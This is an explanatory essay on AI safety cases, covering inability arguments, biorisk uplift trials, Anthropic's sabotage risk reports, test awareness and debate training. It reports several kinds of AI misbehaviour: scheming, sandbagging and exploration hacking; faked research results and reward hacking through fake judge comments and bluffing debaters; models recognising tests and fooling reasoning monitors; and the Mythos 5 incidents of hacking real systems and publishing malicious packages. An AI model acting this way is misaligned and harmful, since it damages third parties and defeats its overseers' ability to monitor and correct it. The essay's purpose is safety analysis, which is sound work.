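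The exercise was more useful for finding weak points than for measuring safety. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top one. If most of the eight doubts are probably justified, a developer has to address them before any overall percentage is very informative. Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritizing them by how likely each is to hold, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

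### A limit that moves

Limiting where a car may drive also reduces what a developer has to prove. In the sum for SimLingo, each situation s added P(s) × P(harm | s) to the total. An operational design domain (ODD) that excludes snow makes P(s) close to zero for snowy roads, so engineers need no evidence about how the car drives there. An inability argument makes P(harm | s) close to zero in every situation, but only for one kind of harm. The developer then needs a complete list of ways to cause that harm instead of a complete list of situations, which was the hard part of the case for SimLingo.

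Engineers choose a car's ODD, whereas testers have to discover the limit of what a language model can do. Engineers can also have the car check a map or a rain sensor to make sure it stays inside its ODD. The language model's limit can move after release because conditions outside the model change, even if the model itself does not. Barrett and colleagues propose the term "contextual doubt" for uncertainty about such conditions, and compare it to the ODD.

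If the danger level on some test is 50, a model scores 30, and better scaffolding adds 10 points a year, the inability argument holds for two years. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety, for instance by finding the hardest version of a task that the model can do and measuring how much easier it is than the dangerous version. The margin has to be largest for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the model once the argument no longer holds.

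Developers of frontier models can no longer argue that their models are generally unable to carry out cyberattacks, because by 2026 such models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. A developer could still make the argument for a much weaker model, or for a narrower harm that testers have shown the model cannot cause.

The change is visible in how companies release their models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement relies on a control argument, and vetting users is probably the closest thing a language model has to an operational design domain (ODD).

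### Biology, where the limit is still in dispute

A model can carry out a cyberattack entirely on a computer, so a test can closely resemble a real attack. Making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work, so a model that answers biology questions well may still be little help to a beginner doing that work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet, and the other half to use the internet plus the leading models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

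Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference could be due to chance. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

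An inability argument depends on an upper limit on how much the models helped, and a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't provide one. So few people finished the core tasks that the result is compatible with models making success 2.6 times as likely, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

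The participants may not have used the models as well as they could have either. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which are obstacles for a real attacker. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

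Tests on a computer had quite different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. If computer tests exaggerate how much a model helps in the laboratory, developers can still safely use them in an inability argument, because a model that fails them would presumably fail in the laboratory too. But if a model passes, the developer can't base an inability argument on that test, even if the model would be of little practical use to an attacker. A laboratory trial takes so long that newer models are released before the results are.

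Anthropic's decisions concern those newer models. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose skills are the main obstacle to developing a new one.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 and concluded, "with some uncertainty", that it had not reached CB-2. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

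The decisions on CB-1 don't contradict the laboratory trial, which used models about a year older and could not rule out substantial help. The trial can't support the decisions on CB-2 because it tested novices on established techniques, whereas CB-2 is about what a well-resourced team could do with a model in place of a rare expert.

According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the September decision on CB-2 rested mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get help from the model. The model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May, so the claim depends heavily on how skilled the participants were and how hard they tried. Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons, according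 to its August *Risk Report* (2026), so anyone comparing its decisions over time has to check that they used the same threshold.

Anthropic doesn't rely on a model's inability alone for CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that the company introduced protections against both kinds of weapon with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it judged that the model had reached only the lower threshold. The post proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model removes the bottlenecks attackers face. A developer could then strengthen its safeguards when a model makes one difficult step easier, before the model can help with all of them.

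## The argument that a capable model will not do the harm

Even if a model could cause serious harm, its developer can argue that it won't. Clymer and colleagues call this a trustworthiness argument. It matters most for harm that no user has asked for. For example, a company that lets a language model write its code and run its experiments needs some reason to think the model won't sabotage that work.

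*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for arguing that a model won't cause serious harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal its developer doesn't share. It suggests three main arguments, which are that the model cannot scheme, that it could scheme but could not do serious damage that way, and that the safeguards around it would hold even if it tried. The paper treats evidence that the model shares its developer's aims only as extra support. It also warns that nobody could yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions involved.

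A series of reports from Anthropic comes closer than any other published work to a full safety case for a deployed language model. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. In 2026, Anthropic published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, an *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview, and broader risk reports in February and August. The August report mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2.

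### Eight routes to harm

The top claim in August is that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in these models is low. Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. This definition excludes honest mistakes.

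Anthropic considers eight routes by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

1. It holds back effort on safety research in general.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It plants backdoors in code to help future misaligned models.
4. It poisons the training data of future models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates independently.
6. It keeps running inside the company without permission.
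7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

These routes break the harm into parts, as the steps of a cyberattack do in Goemans and colleagues' template. They don't divide up the network, so nobody has to know which layers of the model would plant a backdoor.

Anthropic then divides the risk along these routes by the kind of misalignment that might cause it. The total is a sum over the kinds i:

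R = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the misalignment exists, hᵢ is the expected harm if it does, and uᵢ is the share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent. Pervasive misalignment shows up across a wide range of inputs, while context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions so narrow that testers might never create them.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
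|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | It is very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | The expected harm is low | Likely |

To complete the argument, Anthropic also claims that the list of eight routes is sufficient, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and, most importantly, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail without this last one, because those claims depend on the absence of visible misbehaviour being evidence that there is none.

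The claim about covert capabilities is an inability argument. Testers found the models poor at reasoning without writing down the steps, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. A model with strong covert capabilities might sandbag, or fail such tests on purpose, so sandbagging remains a problem even though the developer no longer claims the model is weak in general.

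The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the sum as true by definition but doubts that it helps much, since nobody can measure its terms. Anthropic describes them in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concludes from its claims that the risk along the eight routes is very low, and rates it "low" only out of caution. He points out that Anthropic rates engineered misalignment alone as "low", and a sum cannot be smaller than one of its terms.

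Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it did so because a series of cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. In September it gave Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the same rating and referred back to the August report. Reusing the argument saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the new models are similar enough to the earlier ones in the ways that matter.

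### A falsified experiment

Suppose an Anthropic researcher asks a model to test whether a new training method makes models more honest. The method doesn't work, but the model edits the results to make the method appear to work, and Anthropic uses it on its next model. In this example, the model undermines a particular piece of safety research.

Anthropic knows that its models sometimes misbehave, but argues that they do so in trying to complete their tasks. It says it has seen no sign of hidden aims, and concludes that the known kind of misbehaviour would not lead to deliberate sabotage. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that faked a result to finish a task would mislead the researchers as badly as one that faked it to sabotage their work. A hazard analysis like Kou and colleagues' would record the same unsafe action in both cases.

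The model might also have a fault that Anthropic hasn't discovered. If the fault were pervasive, the model would tamper with many experiments, and Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt this:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed nothing of the kind.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to spot.
- Training is unlikely to have produced a fault that never appeared during training itself.
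- The alignment assessment, a large set of behavioural tests before release, found no such fault.

Most of these arguments rely on Anthropic noticing misbehaviour when it happens, so they are not independent. A model that could hide its misbehaviour well would defeat several of them at once.

A context-dependent fault is harder to exclude. The model might tamper only with research on its own successor, a situation the tests may not include. Anthropic is less confident here, and argues partly that the model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe. In this example, it would need to choose an experiment that matters and fake the data convincingly, and anyone who reran the experiment could expose the fake. Anthropic judges that its current models are not capable enough to carry out a whole plan of this kind. An insider or outside attacker might also have planted the fault,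 but Anthropic thinks few people would have both a motive and the skill to avoid its checks.

If the model tampers with the experiment anyway, the safeguards have to catch it. For harm that the company can still reverse, Anthropic reasons in four steps. The model would probably have to try more than once, many of its attempts would happen where the company is watching, the company would notice at least one, and it would then act in time. If an attempt falls where the company is watching with probability c, and the company notices it there with probability d, the chance of noticing at least one of n attempts is

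1 − (1 − cd)ⁿ

With c = 80% and d = 50%, the company notices a single attempt 40% of the time, but at least one of five attempts 92% of the time. The result depends heavily on n, and a single falsified result might be enough to cause harm if the company bases an important decision on it. The formula also assumes that the company has an independent chance of noticing each attempt. If the model has found a place where nobody looks, c is zero and further attempts don't make detection more likely. Mowshowitz's list of problems that Anthropic disclosed in August includes a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

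He also objects that Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehaviour, so early signs of sabotage may not stand out.

Repeated attempts do not help against a model that copies itself out of the company, because one success could be irreversible. In that case, Anthropic has to argue that it would detect and stop the copying, or limit the harm afterwards. Mowshowitz is unconvinced that it could reliably do either.

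He also doubts the list of routes itself. A developer that thinks of eight dangers and prepares for each has shown little about a ninth. He compares this to using a held-out test set, because success on the eight would be better evidence if Anthropic hadn't prepared for them specifically.

### What became of the 2024 proposal

Anthropic's claim that the model is "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" comes close to Balesni and colleagues' argument that a model cannot scheme, but is weaker. Anthropic's point about how many things the model would have to get right is a version of Balesni and colleagues' argument that a scheming model could do no serious damage.

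They would have given most weight to safeguards that hold even against a model that is trying to defeat them. Anthropic meets this demand only in part. It claims that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe in most cases, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive, which is when they would matter most. Tests of the safeguards have also been limited. Three days after publishing the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

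The role of alignment has changed the most. Balesni and colleagues treated evidence of good intentions as a supplement, but much of the argument in Anthropic's reports depends on it. The Opus 4.6 report begins with expectations based on earlier models and on training, then presents the alignment assessment, and then argues that the model could not have undermined that assessment.

### METR's reviews

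METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed most of these reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the trial run, for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR and an internal Anthropic team both endorsed the overall rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

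METR has disagreed more sharply with Anthropic about a separate danger, that models might automate AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from this as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer can therefore be right about the level of risk even if its argument is poor or one of its supporting claims is wrong.

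A review's value depends on what the reviewers can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the August report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers in this position can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence they are given, but they can't check whether that evidence is complete or look for transcripts that would contradict it.

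METR later got far more access for its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing.

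The redactions matter for a safety case because an outside reader learns what METR concluded but has to trust that the evidence supports it. This is a bigger problem when the evidence is ambiguous. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another careful reviewer might have reached a different conclusion. The pilot partly addressed this, since Anthropic asked both groups of reviewers to comment on whether its redactions were appropriate.

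### Clean results and recognised tests

Behavioural tests provide much of the evidence that a model will not misuse its abilities. Testers put the model in a situation where it could do harm, such as finding a password it shouldn't use, and record what it does. Feakins and colleagues object that developers who argue this way call a system safe because they cannot find anything wrong with it.

By the 3/p rule, 3,000 scenarios without sabotage would support the claim that the sabotage rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only in situations like those tested. Unlike a car on a test track, a language model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour as a result.

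A model may also suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity, showed this in about 29% of Mythos Preview's behavioural test transcripts. If testers discarded that share of 3,000 clean scenarios, 2,130 would remain, and the supported rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 710.

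The average probably understates this loss for the most serious scenarios, because a scenario in which a model could seize control of a data centre is hard to make realistic. If the model recognised 95% of the scenarios about serious sabotage as tests, only 150 of 3,000 would count, and they would support only a claim that the rate is below 1 in 50.

This correction also treats recognition as a matter of chance. A model with something to hide would have more reason to look for signs of a test. If it recognised every test and behaved well, it would get the same perfect score as a harmless model, so the score would not help an assessor tell them apart. Anthropic argues that test awareness only partly undermines its assessment, but lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it thinks. Mowshowitz expects test awareness to undermine the assessment much more if the model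 is dangerous, which is what the assessment exists to detect.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran into this problem when they tried to train deception away. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. They taught two OpenAI models a short set of written principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations:

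| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold in tests that differed from the training. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised a test of their alignment. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware that it was being tested, and more when they made it less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

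The 0.4% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. The real rate would be lower because the researchers designed their environments to tempt the models, and most real tasks offer no such temptation. But if models are less aware of being tested in ordinary use, that would make the rate higher. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

### What interpretability adds

Anthropic could detect Mythos Preview's unwritten suspicions of being tested only with interpretability tools. These tools let testers estimate how many of their scenarios to discount. Researchers can also suppress the internal pattern associated with suspecting a test, rerun the scenario and see whether the model behaves worse. Guo and colleagues used the same principle in an experiment on a driving network when they deleted the records of individual vehicles.

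These patterns are not components, however, because nobody specified them in advance. Researchers find a pattern such as "this is a test" only after training, and they can't rule out that the network also holds the same information elsewhere. No one can assign the pattern a share of an allowed failure rate. After more training, the pattern may have changed, so researchers have to look for it again.

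It is more useful to treat such a pattern as an instrument reading. A clear sign that the model suspects a test, or that its written reasoning leaves something out, can defeat a claim. Finding no such sign supports a claim only to the extent that researchers know their tools would have detected one. All four losses from having a single learned model remain, although researchers have a better chance of finding out why a particular test went wrong.

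### Treating the real world as a simulation

The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating happened during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026. Its models had to find a secret string on a target machine and were told they had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and in four incidents they broke into real organisations' systems.

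Mythos 5 went furthest. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and needed an email address to register. It first tried to pay for a phone number with other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. When that failed, it opened an account with a free disposable email service and uploaded three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

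The model's written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that description and said the incidents were closer to operational failures. Researchers then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. They also restarted the model partway through with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

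Testers usually worry that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Mythos 5 showed the opposite problem when it did harm while describing real systems as a test. This is also a defeater for the inference from tests to deployment. An assessor can't dismiss bad behaviour in an obvious simulation on the grounds that the model recognised that nothing was at stake, since the model may also describe real work as a simulation and behave the same way.

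Two other models failed in different ways:

- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually kept attacking, so stopping may have been luck.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

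The incidents also weaken the evidence from written reasoning. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. New monitors that read the models' reasoning made the same mistake when Anthropic tested them. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that accepts this claim once will probably accept it again, which breaks the independence assumed in the formula for catching repeated attempts. Five attempts may therefore be little easier to catch than one.

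Some of the evidence fits Anthropic's claim that the models lack hidden aims. The models pursued only the tasks they had, worked alone and did not try to conceal their actions. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. But the harm to the companies didn't require hidden aims, which is a reason to take carelessness as seriously as scheming.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so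 Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies about real-world behavior.

The incidents also show that failure rates depend heavily on the situation. In its first search, Anthropic looked through about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also from Anthropic, covers a different exercise, in which testers at the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The two counts use different definitions of an incident, and both exercises ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. Even so, the gap is far too large for one overall rate to describe how Mythos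 5 behaves. A safety case would have to state a separate rate for each kind of work the developer gives the model.

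## The argument from how a language model is trained

A model may recognise behavioural tests for misalignment, so a developer might prefer to argue from how the model was trained. If training rewards honest answers and the model has learned to earn nearly all the available reward, its answers should be honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a safety case. The argument depends on what the training rewards, whereas Wayve's development-stage evidence shows that qualified people followed a sound process.

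The reward has to come from someone who can tell which answers are honest. When a model does a week's research overnight, nobody has time to check all of it. Buhl and colleagues address this with debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018.

### Two copies and a judge

In debate, two copies of a model argue before a judge, and the winner gets the reward. Suppose one copy, Alice, reports that a new training method makes models more honest. The other, Bob, objects that the retrained models got easier test questions. Alice replies that all the questions came from the same file. Bob points to a line of code that loads a different file for the retrained models. The judge can settle the debate by reading that line, without understanding the whole experiment.

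A debate follows only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument. Buhl and colleagues compare it to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence of who is better even though the players try few of the possible moves. They want debate to reach the same verdict that judges would reach if they could feasibly consider every argument and counterargument.

Their imaginary model is a research agent inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The safety case makes four claims:

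| Claim | Evidence it needs | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| The debate game rewards honesty | A proof that debate matches the full examination, and trials showing that judges are accurate | Proofs for some kinds of argument, and mixed results from judges |
| Training has taught the model to play well | A proof that good players are possible with realistic computing power, signs that training has levelled off, and a guarantee that the model has not held back | Some theory and early training experiments, but no such guarantee |
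| The model stays honest in deployment | Evidence that training continues, often enough and correctly configured | A proposed procedure |
| The deployment tolerates some errors | An analysis of how many bad actions serious harm would take | An outline for one of three threats |

Honesty here means giving correct answers, so even an unintentional mistake counts as dishonesty. Buhl and colleagues say the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They wrote it largely to identify missing research.

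### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can fail if Alice builds an argument whose flaw is too hard to find. Suppose she claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't tell which.

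If one of Alice's ten claims is false and Bob has to guess which, he has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. Alice can then divide the range that claim covers into ten smaller ranges and make a claim about each. After four rounds, his chance of having picked the false claim every time is 1 in 10,000. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has come up in debates between people as well as in theory.

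Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a fix in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's claims instead of having to find the flaw. Alice gets a reward only if she can identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob would give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably show that he is wrong, and she gets very little reward for her obfuscated argument.

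The repair creates a difficulty for honest arguments. If a true conclusion needs every one of 50 claims to be right, Bob can defeat it by doubting each of them slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to find a stable argument, meaning one that small errors are unlikely to overturn. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability

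ρ × ε

of being wrong, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is.

Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because two-thirds of the studies found that it did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. But if only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single error overturns the majority, so ρ = 50 and the conclusion could have a 50% chance of being wrong.

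An honest Bob can still win, on average, against an unstable false argument. Instability therefore makes debate less useful but not less safe, since the worst result is that a true argument loses. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of true arguments that could lose, because they usually depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could put those steps into a form that a computer can check.

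The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof's upper bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with every extra claim Alice makes at one step, so the guarantee is practical only if she makes a few claims at a time, and the bound would be far too large to be practical with 99 studies.

The original proof also contained a mistake in its definition of stability, which broke the main theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in a July 2026 revision. Buhl and colleagues had built their example around this protocol before it was published. An assessor would therefore want independent experts, or a computer where possible, to check any proof that a safety case relies on so heavily.

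Three months after that correction, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published a protocol whose guarantee holds for each question. Alice states which of her claims are true. Bob can either make her lose by showing that her argument is too sensitive, or choose one claim to debate further. If she falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support her, at least a quarter of the studies she relies on do not support her, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by picking one at random.

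Each further level of argument multiplies Bob's chance of catching a false claim by at least 1/ρ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance in each debate, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every branch would take nearly a million judgements if each claim rested on 99 others. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which should make training easier. But the protocol rejects unstable arguments, and Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that uses human judgement only for verdicts can do substantially better.

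All these proofs assume that the judge's final verdict is correct, and they leave other gaps. Alice might use a word in different senses in different branches of her argument, and a judge who sees only one branch would miss it. Some true claims may be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's hunch that an experiment is not worth running.

### How good are the judges?

Random mistakes by judges should average out over many debates, but training would teach the model to exploit any mistake that judges make consistently. Experiments on judging therefore matter a great deal to this safety case.

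*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. The participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the subject.

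After a debate, the share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When participants instead questioned a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either statement, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate helped, but 57.6% is still a poor reward signal, since random guessing would be right half the time. Combining several people's votes, with some counting for more than others, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

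*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy in judging the claims rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with a single adviser.

Training takes far more judgements than people can supply, so Buhl and colleagues expect a model to simulate the human judge. Model judges have had less consistent results. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 experiment, models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, against 70.1% for the people themselves. This difference shows that the simulated judges did not behave quite like the people they stood in for, so trials with human judges would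 be weaker evidence about the model that gives the rewards in training.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer, a copy of it acted as critic, and the weaker model judged. The critic was free to agree with the answer. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. (The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.)

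In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. In one of these two pairs, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Before relying on debate, a developer could measure whether the critic spots wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the criticism. At this stage, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rounds.

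### What happens when models train on debate

Judging finished debates is easier than judging a model trained for weeks to win them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the harder case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One debater, Alice, solved the problem, and the other, Bob, criticised her solution. The judge voted eight times, and each debater's reward was their share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

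For comparison, they trained one version with the judge but no critic, and another directly on the right answers:

| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the right answers. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak later in training. With no critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained fake comments from the judge or a critic. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters for research tasks, where a developer has no answer key to show when to stop training.

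The result depended on limiting Bob's criticisms to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches models to exploit the judge by default. They contrast their findings with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious criticisms.

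Even with the limit, Bob did not become honest. Late in training he rarely conceded that a solution was right, and he quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations. Alice and Bob are the same network with different instructions, so the model that answered more accurately as Alice had also learned to bluff as Bob. This weakens a safety case that depends on honesty being the winning strategy for both debaters. An assessor would want to know what prevents the agent from bluffing in its research.

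### Strategies the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. Suppose Alice's usual strategy earns an average reward of 0.6, and an honest one that she uses once in 10 million debates would earn 0.9. In a million debates, she has only about a 10% chance of using the honest strategy even once. Her reward levels off at 0.6, so the training looks finished.

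A model can miss a strategy during training by accident, but it might also avoid one on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce it. Researchers call this deliberate avoidance exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back and found that these models could resist reinforcement learning, although simple forms of this were detectable.

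Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much higher rewards. They admit that nobody knows how to get one. One idea is to take many attempts from a trusted model, keep the best, and use its reward as the minimum the trained model should achieve. Another is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further to beat her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence she was already playing well. But Bob might be holding back too, since he starts as a copy of the same model.

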